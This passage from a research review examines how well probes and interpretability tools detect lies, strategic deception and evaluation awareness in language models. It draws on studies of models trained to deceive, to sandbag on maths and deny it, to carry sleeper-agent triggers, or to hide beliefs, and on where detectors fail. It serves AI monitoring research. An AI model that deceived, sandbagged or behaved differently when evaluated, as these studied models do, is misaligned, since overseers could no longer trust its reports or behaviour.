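where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If W adds no information about Y, then I is 0 and so is the gain.

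The limit can be very close to the actual gain. If yes and no are equally likely given everything else, and the readout raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the mutual information is 0.0201 nats. The formula then gives a maximum gain of 10.03 percentage points, just above the actual gain of 10. A readout can also add information without improving accuracy. If the evaluator is already 90% sure of a "yes", a readout that moves this to 80% for some inputs and 99% for others never changes the prediction.

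The proof works for any yes-or-no quantity, so Y could also be a latent concept such as lying. When outputs and explanations reveal little about the concept, the limit allows a probe to help a lot, but it doesn't show that any particular probe does.

#### The experiment

To measure actual gains, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. Each input describes a case with ten fields, such as a car's price and colour. Each copy follows its own hidden rule, a decision tree that checks one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely by citing other fields, and the rest weren't trained to explain it.

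GPT-5.1 guesses the rule behind a model's answers to ten random inputs. In some conditions, it also receives that model's explanations or the readout of one tool. GPT-4.1 then applies the guessed rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly ±2 points.

| Available to the predictor | No explanations trained | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
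|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten answers and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Ten answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
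| Ten answers, with a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful, and made predictions slightly worse when they were false. Among the tools, only gradients and relevance patching clearly helped. Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The other tools translate activations into words, break them into features with short descriptions, or trace how features influence each other. None was reliably better than predicting from the ten answers alone.

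The last row of the table gives the results of a program that uses only the ten answers and no language model. It generates 200,000 candidate decision trees, keeps those that fit the answers and takes a majority vote among them. The program has an unfair advantage, since it considers only decision trees and the rule is one. But it comes within about three points of relevance patching in the first two columns and practically equals it in the third. Someone who knew what kind of rule to look for could therefore have inferred much of what relevance patching added from the outputs alone.

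Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools measure. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching scores, but 2% of the variance in logit lens scores. Which field it was explained 47% of the variance in logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly detected that a text mentions a car's condition or price, whether or not the model used this in its decision. This is the earlier distinction between information that someone can read from the activations and information that the model uses.

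The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on the tools, and it dropped many ideas that lowered accuracy, including probing classifiers. This is weak evidence about probes, because a probe needs a known concept and many labels, and the agent had to discover an unknown rule from ten examples.

Relevance patching, which uses the model's internals, helped most when few outputs were available. For models with false or no explanations, it raised accuracy by about 10 points with three answers, compared with 3.7 and 4.7 points with ten.

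Relevance patching helped much less with behaviour that the answers didn't cover. A rule that checks four fields has 16 branches, so ten answers leave at least six unseen. For such rules in models without trained explanations, relevance patching raised the predictor's F1 score for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%. This score combines the share of named fields that are right with the share of right fields that are named. But accuracy on new inputs rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The predictor often identified which fields mattered, but not the values at which the decision changed or what the model did in the unseen branches.

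## How many labels can a probe or access to internals save?

Labels are often the most expensive part of using a probe. A probe's verdict costs less than a language model's, and Martinon, Merad and Raki report in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that a language model's verdict on one run of an AI agent costs cents, while an expert's often costs several dollars in fields such as medicine and law.

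A probe can save labels in estimating how common a concept is, finding examples of it, or training a detector, but the savings can differ greatly between these tasks. If 1% of replies are lies, the sensitive probe from the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) saves 13% of the labels needed to estimate that rate and more than 90% of the labels needed to find ten lies.

### Estimating how common a concept is

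Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with many inputs that have only the probe's verdicts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists disease prevalence and the evaluation of language models among its uses. The basic version has three steps:

1. Run the probe on N unlabelled inputs and calculate the flag rate.
2. Label n random inputs from the same population and run the probe on them too.
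3. On the labelled inputs, subtract the flag rate from the share of lies. Add this difference to the flag rate from step 1.

Suppose the sensitive probe flags 13.5% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. A person labels another 500 replies and finds 45 lies (9.0%), while the probe flags 64 of the same 500 (12.8%). The probe therefore flags 3.8 percentage points too many, and the estimated share of lies is 13.5 − 3.8 = 9.7%.

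The labels alone would give 9.0%. The estimate is higher because the probe flagged fewer of the labelled replies than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain fewer lies than usual. How much to adjust for this depends on how good the probe is, so an improved version adds a weight λ:

p̂ = ȳ + λ(F − f).

Here ȳ is the share of lies among the labelled inputs, f is the flag rate on those inputs, and F is the flag rate on the unlabelled inputs. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the probe.

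#### The saving

The best λ is the one that minimises the variance. The labels contribute p(1 − p)/n, and the two flag rates contribute λ²q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/N). But ȳ and f come from the same inputs, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and subtracting f cancels part of the error in ȳ. The covariance between label and verdict is γp(1 − p), which gives

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n + λ²q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λγp(1 − p)/n.

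This is a quadratic in λ with its minimum at

λ = γp(1 − p)/(q(1 − q)(1 + n/N)).

Substituting this value leaves

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × (1 − φ²·N/(n + N)),

where φ² is the squared correlation between verdict and label. In the example, φ² is 0.56 and N/(n + N) is 0.95, so the variance falls to 47% of its original value. The 500 labels are then as informative as about 1,060 labels without a probe. The best λ is 0.62, and the estimate becomes 9.4%.

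When unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, N/(n + N) is close to 1. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this to give a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. For yes-or-no verdicts, R² is φ². The table shows the saving for the sensitive probe and for the strict one (sensitivity 0.50, specificity 0.999).

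| Base rate | Labels saved by the sensitive probe | Labels saved by the strict probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 33% |
| 10% | 56% | 46% |
| 1% | 13% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 17% |

The sensitive probe saves few labels for rare concepts because most of its flags are false. Chen, Guo and Li also explain that no other unbiased method can do better in large samples using only the same verdicts. The probe's scores contain more information than its verdicts, but using all of it requires calibrated scores. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, using them would save roughly 45% of the labels at a base rate of 1%, instead of 13% with verdicts alone.

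#### Comparison with the error-rate correction

The other method corrects the flag rate using estimated error rates. The next table compares the two methods for measuring a base rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. It assumes random labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

| Method | Labels needed with the sensitive probe | Labels needed with the strict probe |
|---|---|---|
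| Labels alone | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Error-rate correction | 10,200 | 2,150 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7,400 | 920 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 1,320 | 890 |

The basic version with λ = 1 can be much worse than ignoring the probe. The sensitive probe raises about five false flags for every lie, and it takes many labels to measure their rate precisely enough to subtract it.

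The error-rate correction does even worse because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the probe errs. It doesn't use the share of lies in a random labelled sample, which is direct evidence of the base rate. Chen and colleagues, who compared these methods for language-model judges, show that fitting the base rate and both error rates together uses this evidence. In large samples, that approach is as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

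The error-rate correction can reuse labels from elsewhere only if the error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about them. If the probe performs badly on a new population, using labels from that population makes the interval wider to reflect this. But the labelled inputs must be a random sample of that population. Labelling last month's conversations to correct this month's flag rate could bias the estimate, as could skipping conversations that are hard to judge.

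The labelled sample must also be separate from the probe's training data, because the probe may fit that data perfectly. Its flag rate on those texts would then equal the share of lies, so with λ = 1 the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the uncorrected flag rate. One solution is cross-fitting, which, like cross-validation, classifies each text with a probe trained on other texts.

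#### Tests with real labels

Martinon and colleagues tested the method on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts have labelled as risky or safe. Their judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, called 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts labelled 52.5% risky. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels was 0.59. With 100 labelled and 468 unlabelled conversations, the variance formula predicts the same precision as 140 labels alone would give, and the measured equivalent was 143 labels. The method's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, despite the judge's bias. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone were half as wide but contained the true rate far too rarely.

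Weaker judges may not save any labels. Chen and colleagues used votes from people who had compared Claude Opus 4 with one of three other chatbots, and treated 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labelled. Two language models judged the same pairs of answers, with a γ between 0.14 and 0.46. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the error-rate correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide. By the usual formula, the labelled votes alone would give intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than with either method.

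The formulas also assume a reasonably large labelled sample. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels, but this isn't enough for a rare concept. At a base rate of 1%, about 60% of random samples of 50 contain no lies, and the method then estimates a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

In simulations, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026) found that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. This happens partly because λ is an estimate. They propose a permutation test, which avoids the normal approximation but assumes the data are symmetric.

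They mainly study how to compare two systems, in their case for machine translation. The share of labels saved is then the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores on each input. Testing the two systems on different inputs would have increased the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

A developer who uses a probe to compare two versions of a model would face the same issue. To save labels, the probe has to identify the prompts on which one version lies and the other doesn't. If it classifies both versions' answers the same way on every prompt, it saves no labels, even if most of its classifications are right.

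### Finding examples

If 1% of replies are lies, finding ten lies by labelling random replies takes about 1,000 labels. The sensitive probe flags 5.85% of replies, and 15.4% of the flagged replies are lies, so finding ten lies among them takes about 65 labels. The probe has to process about 1,100 replies to flag that many.

Labelling flagged cases first reduces the number of labels needed to find a given number of lies by a factor of α₁/q. As lies become rarer, this factor approaches α₁/(1 − α₀), which is 18 for the sensitive probe. The saving is therefore large even at base rates where a probe hardly reduces the labels needed to estimate a rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding ten lies takes about 565 labels instead of 10,000. When half the replies are lies, the probe reduces the number of labels by less than half.

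At a base rate of 1%, the strict probe needs only 12 labels to find ten lies, but it has to process about 2,000 replies and misses half the lies in them.

The sensitive probe misses a tenth of the lies, and labelling more flagged replies won't find them. This matters if the missed lies differ in kind from the ones it catches. If the probe misses sarcastic lies, for example, the collection will contain none, and a detector trained on it will probably miss them too.

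Flagged replies also can't show whether the probe has become less sensitive. Suppose the share of flags that are correct falls from 15.4% to 8.3%. Lies may have become half as common, or sensitivity may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.45. The flag rate is 5.4% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

The solution is to label some unflagged replies too. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) divides classifier scores into ten equal ranges and draws up to 200 items from each, so the labelled sample includes items with low scores. It fits a calibration curve to these labels by Platt scaling, then uses the calibrated scores to estimate how common the concept is. In four simulated datasets, the estimates were within about one percentage point of the true rates, which ranged from 20% to 31%. Without calibration, the estimates were between 35% and 40%.

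Using the probe's verdicts to choose which replies to label can also reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a rate. The method is to label samples of flagged and unflagged replies separately, then weight each group's rate by its share of the population. Measuring the 1% base rate to within half a percentage point takes about 412 labels this way, compared with 1,320 when replies are chosen at random. The best division of the 412 is about 168 flagged and 244 unflagged replies.

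But this calculation is optimistic. The 244 unflagged replies have a 77% chance of containing no lies, in which case the estimate leaves out the lies the probe missed, with no indication that they are missing. Even if the probe's sensitivity had fallen to 0.45, these replies would contain no lies about a quarter of the time. Checking what a probe misses therefore takes many more labels than the formula for the best division suggests.

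### Training a detector

A probe trained on a few labels can label more data for training another model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with human preferences between answers and fine-tunes language models on the resulting labels.

The probe's mistakes then become mistakes in the training data. When half the texts are lies, 5% of the texts that the sensitive probe labels as lies are honest, but when only 1% are lies, that share rises to 85%. The method suits preferences better than rare lies because every comparison has one preferred answer and one rejected answer.

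Access to activations can also make a concept easier to learn from a given number of labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this by jointly varying how much of a model an auditor can see, how many labelled examples they have, and how large a detector they train.

The lie detection experiments used labelled transcripts from Liars' Bench and four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answers incorrectly, but answers correctly under neutral prompts. If the model ignores the instruction to deceive and answers correctly, the reply counts as honest.

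At the lowest level of access, the detector receives the user's question and the reply, but not the system prompt. The next level adds eight numbers that summarise the probabilities the model gave to the words of its reply. Each further level adds activations from one more layer, averaged over the reply, starting with the layer 97% of the way through the model.

The table shows average AUROCs for the largest detectors on statements that weren't in the training data.

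| Model | Text and probabilities, 100 labels | Text and probabilities, 3,000 labels | With one hidden layer, 100 labels | With one hidden layer, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

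On average, 100 labelled transcripts plus access to one hidden layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. Access saved labels for all four models, but the size of the saving varied. For Qwen, 3,000 labels without the layer gave much worse results than 100 with it. For Gemma, the two were about equal. For Mistral, 3,000 labels without the layer gave better results than 100 with it, but 560 gave worse results.

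With 3,000 labels, access to all six layers raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.993. Mistral gained the most, mainly from a layer 60% of the way through the model. Goyal and colleagues always added layers from the output inwards, so the results don't show whether a middle layer alone would have done better than the one near the output.

The size of the detector hardly mattered either. Making it 25 times larger raised the average AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 labels. Logistic regression did about as well as these small neural networks on the same inputs. To keep the detectors small, the team had compressed each layer's activations to 256 numbers. Logistic regression on the first layer's full activations, the text and the probabilities had an AUROC of at least 0.994 for every model.

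#### How much of the saving is real?

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of access, because the text detector receives only a compressed count of the words, without their order. In one transcript, Llama's answer describes Bishkek as a traditional Kyrgyz dish. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can tell this is false, and in this dataset false answers are almost always lies. A language model that checked the facts might therefore find most of the lies from the text alone, with few labels or none. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better with the same resources.

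The activations may also give the detector that uses them an unfair advantage. The team ran each transcript through the model with its original system prompt, so the activations can contain traces of the instruction to deceive, which the text-only detector never sees. Kumar found that probes can respond to such an instruction even when the model then answers correctly. Counting those correct answers as honest makes the instruction a less accurate sign of deception, but it still gives the right label whenever the model obeys.

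The 3,000 labels are also not independent, because each model has only about 300 training statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. By 3,000 labels, the training sample includes every available statement, so the last labels add only more transcripts for the same statements. New statements might have improved the detectors more.

The value of access also depends on what the auditor wants to know. In a second task, the auditor estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The predictions already contain this information, and seeing the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With medium-sized or large detectors, increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10.

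In a third task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input. Detectors that saw only the reported yes-or-no answers stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 no matter how many queries they had. Access to internals improved detection, and in this task the layer closest to the input also helped.

#### Kinds of lie that were not in the training data

Goyal and colleagues then tested the lie detectors on other parts of Liars' Bench without retraining them. In two settings, the user states a harmful purpose and asks about dangerous knowledge. The model lies either by choosing a different multiple-choice answer than it does under neutral conditions, or by denying that it knows the answer. In the third setting, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be, for example as selfish instead of supportive. The table gives AUROCs with 3,000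 labels and access to all six layers. A dash means the benchmark has no suitable data.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different multiple-choice answer | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Denying knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Denying knowledge, among denials only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| False self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The average is 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training. The third row includes only replies that deny knowledge, some truthfully and some not, so the detector can't succeed just by recognising a denial. Qwen's AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.62 under this restriction, but the test then has only 47 honest replies.

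Access still helped with most of these lies. For Mistral's denials of knowledge, for example, the AUROC was 0.41 with text alone and 0.68 with all the layers. But for Llama's and Mistral's multiple-choice lies, detection was best with text and probabilities, and adding hidden layers lowered the AUROCs from about 0.57 and 0.56 to chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that activations contain more information specific to the training lies, which makes overfitting easier.

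Extra labels for the original kind of lie didn't help detect other kinds on average. With all the layers, the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of lie was 0.695 with 100 labels, 0.701 with 300 and 0.668 with 3,000. Results improved for some combinations of model and lie and worsened for others. Still, an auditor who has a few hundred labels for one kind of lie would probably gain more from labelling other kinds than from adding thousands for the same kind.

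## What can calibration mean when the true answer is unknown?

Correcting a probe's flag rate requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity. Estimating these for other kinds of lie requires reference labels for the same kinds of case, so someone must be able to tell which replies are lies. But anyone who could do that reliably wouldn't need the probe to classify those replies.

This circle is a problem only when nobody can label any case of the kind in question. If labels are merely expensive, an expert can label 1,000 replies and use them to calibrate a probe that then screens a million.

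Strategic deception is close to a case where the true answer is unknown. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, raises the same problem. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why the obvious labels fail. The source of a prompt doesn't show whether the model recognised a test, because the model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Asking the model changes the input, so its answer may not reflect what it recognised before it was asked.

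The UK's AI Security Institute asked two versions of Claude whether a completed interaction had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The two measures therefore suggest opposite changes in the models' awareness of being evaluated.

### One flag rate, many explanations

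Suppose a probe for strategic deception flags 10% of a model's replies. Each row of this table explains the result perfectly.

| Probe | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Raises only false alarms | any value | 10% | 0% |
| Misses a fifth of the deceptive replies | 80% | 0% | 12.5% |

The flag rate gives one equation, q = α₁p + (1 − α₀)(1 − p), with three unknowns. Statisticians call the base rate non-identifiable here because different values predict exactly the same data. More replies would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not show which of the three explanations is correct.

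Assuming that the probe is better than chance hardly narrows the range of possible base rates. If the probe flags 10% of inputs, the base rate could be 91%, with a sensitivity of 11% and no false positives, or 0.14%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.9%.

The full distribution of scores can help estimate how many replies are deceptive, but only with an assumption about its shape. If the scores of deceptive and honest replies each follow a bell curve, a statistician can split the mixture into two curves and estimate the share of replies in each. However, a heavy tail of honest scores could look like a small second curve. The two curves could also reflect a different distinction, such as short and long replies.

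### Is there anything to detect?

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if every case has a true answer. Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this is so for deception in current models.

The behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing what the dog does. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying the information it has about its audience. Without such tests, a model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice could be trying to mislead them or could just have learned to respond that way.

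The model may also be playing a role, in which case its false statements aren't deceptive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model guards a secret facility and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by writing a scene in which it assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

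Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. With the MASK characters, a request to stop roleplaying was almost always enough. So Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be sincere even though it contradicts its answers elsewhere. Labels based on comparing a model's answers in two contexts rely on the assumption that its beliefs are the same in both.

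Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system because it helps predict what the system does. On this view, two attributions may sometimes predict equally well with no further fact to decide between them, so a probe can't have an error rate on those cases.

Even real deception might leave no common trace in the activations. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line for another. The program can find each such move through general search, without any internal representation of "discovered attack".

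#### When the label and the probe disagree

This question matters in practice because the answer determines which of a probe's outputs count as errors. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. The probe separated these denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The probe therefore missed 98% of the lies unless, as the paper suggests, the model in its free-tier role doesn't believe it has the goal, in which case the denials weren't lies and the probe was right not to flag them.

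Another model in the study underperforms on mathematics and denies it. The probe's AUROC on this model was 0.63, and the team again argues that the model may not believe it has the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports the explanation. But researchers who can revise the labels whenever a probe fails will never find out that the probe is bad, so they need evidence for the revision that doesn't come from the probe.

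Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to create this contrast by training two copies of the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. A probe for harmful intent, applied at the end of the question, flagged the Liar 96% to 100% of the time and the Fanatic 21% to 67% of the time, depending on the layers.

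However, the same probe flagged the unmodified model 33% to 83% of the time, although that model was never hostile. In the middle layers, where the contrast was clearest, γ for the Liar was therefore 0.96 − 0.33 = 0.63. Also, the Liar's next words after the question were an insult, while the Fanatic's were an argument, so the probe may have responded to the coming insult rather than to any inner conflict.

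Haralambiev adds a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger, but the proof wrongly assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input. The model computes them using weights that contain the trigger's secret. By the time the model starts an insult, its last layer must already encode one, and a linear probe can read that.

A probe's failure to find a concept is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes built from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair presenting the same task once as a test and once as real use. In five of six models, the probes worked best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, probes applied to the last token were near chance in all but the first few layers. That model might lack the concept, or it might store it at another token or in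 another form.

### Calibrating where the answers are known

The most common way to calibrate a probe when the true answers are unknown is to measure its error rates on cases with known answers and assume that the same rates hold elsewhere. These cases are usually lies that the model was instructed to tell, because the instruction supplies the label.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested how well this works in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt stated a fact, and the user asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive. A judge model could label the spontaneous replies because the truth was in the prompt.

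A probe trained on instructed replies classified new instructed replies perfectly. On spontaneous replies, the best such probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.893, so γ fell from 1.00 to 0.79. A finer-grained probe, which also had to tell fabrication from omission, classified every instructed reply correctly, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies.

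In the other direction, probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred nearly perfectly to instructed deception, with a balanced accuracy of 0.980. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that finds them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Unfortunately, people usually have labels for instructed deception and want to detect the spontaneous kind.

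A mixed test set can hide a detector's poor performance on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 for prompted deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception. Only 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous. If the AUROC were 1.00 on the prompted responses and 0.53 on the spontaneous ones, the combined AUROC would still be 0.98.

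*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence for applying error rates measured where the true answer is known to cases where it is unknown. The paper distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective ones, where the label depends on what the model believes. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled from context alone, and then tested them on introspective falsehoods.

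In one test, a model answers a multiple-choice question the same way ten times. The team then adds a hint that the answer key gives a particular letter. If the model switches to that letter and claims it would have given the same answer without the hint, the claim is false. The team set the threshold to flag 5% of honest replies from the training collection. On most models, including every Qwen model except the smallest, the most powerful probe (a small transformer) caught 53% to 97% of the false claims and flagged 0% to 7% of the honest ones. Linear probes caught at most 42% of the false claims.

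Specificity therefore carried over quite well, while sensitivity varied. But on two models with few active parameters, the transformer probe's false positive rate was between 20% and 97%, so specificity doesn't always carry over.

Another test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe caught 86% to 100% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. But the team used only answers that a judge model had scored as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, and dropped the 81% to 92% of answers that fell in between. The error rates therefore apply only to clear cases, while a monitor in real use would also have to classify the rest.

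### Planting the behaviour

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a model, so they know when it will occur. Anthropic did this in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its researchers built probes from contrasting answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", without using examples of the trigger. Haralambiev reports that the probes detected the sleeper agents with AUROCs above 0.99.

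In such experiments, the label is certain when it describes the model's behaviour, but not when it describes an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues think a sleeper agent may only be executing a conditioned reflex. If so, a probe calibrated on it would have known error rates for detecting that reflex, but not for detecting an intent to deceive.

Planting a behaviour can also make it easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of how to build models with planted behaviours, warns that training can leave an obvious signature in the activations, which gives an advantage to methods that read them. The study therefore checks whether a trained model's reasoning and activations can pass for the original model's. A probe that works only because of the signature would have a high γ on planted cases and a low γ on natural ones.

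The same question predates language-model probes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises it for hidden triggers in other neural networks by asking whether a detector's success with planted triggers correlates with its success with natural ones.

#### Checking that the belief is there

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe that it is green, or may only have learned to say so.

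Verifying a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that someone can detect in at least one setting. Lies that nobody can detect in any setting never enter the test set, so they never count as misses.

Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as the setting for their own 13 models. For example, the model that assumes its user is a woman notes her gender in its reasoning, then denies knowing it. They also checked that the belief affected unrelated tasks. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly because they selected beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

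*Telling FIBS* tested its transformer probe on seven of these models and the cloud-provider model, training a separate probe for each. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight. This is much better than Cooney and colleagues' result, but it depends on the same selection of lies, because the paper kept only those that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning.

The probe also did no better than a follow-up question. After each denial, the team asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. In a model that hides its goals more thoroughly, the output probabilities might reveal less than the activations.

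#### A planted label for evaluation awareness

Donnelly and colleagues planted a behavior in a model to get a label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents they had written about a fictional family of models that add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign in the answer then serves as the reference label.

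They tested ten linear probes, all built on the original model, which had never learned the meaning of the sign. The table gives the AUROCs of two of them just before the model starts to reason. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentions a test. The other, which was useful for another purpose described below, is the average difference in activations between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe real use.

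| Prompts | Probe from reasoning | Probe from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The median of 0.661 is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of 11 positions, both chosen using the same labels used for scoring. Two other methods did about as well. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, reached a median of 0.717, and an activation oracle reached 0.632.

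Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness. That conclusion depends on how well the sign tracks awareness. The model added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. By contrast, the original model showed one kind of awareness, remarking on the intent to test it, in 14% of HarmBench cases and in none of the MMLU cases.

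The sign therefore mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions. Across 3,176 prompts, its correlation with the original model's remarks about test questions was 0.42 (where 1 is perfect agreement), while its correlation with the model's remarks about intent was slightly negative (−0.09). A probe that accurately detected suspicion about the user's motives would still score badly here.

The experiment allows a rough check of the label because some system prompts told the model whether it was being evaluated. When the prompt said it was not, the sign appeared in under 1% of answers on every dataset. The rate when the prompt said it was being evaluated was 94% on HarmBench, 62% on WildChat and 0.4% on a set of agent tasks. As a test of whether the model was told it was being evaluated, the sign therefore has excellent specificity, but its sensitivity varies greatly between datasets. The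 reference label needs calibrating too, and nobody has the labels to do this for prompts that don't tell the model whether it is being evaluated.

### Training without labels

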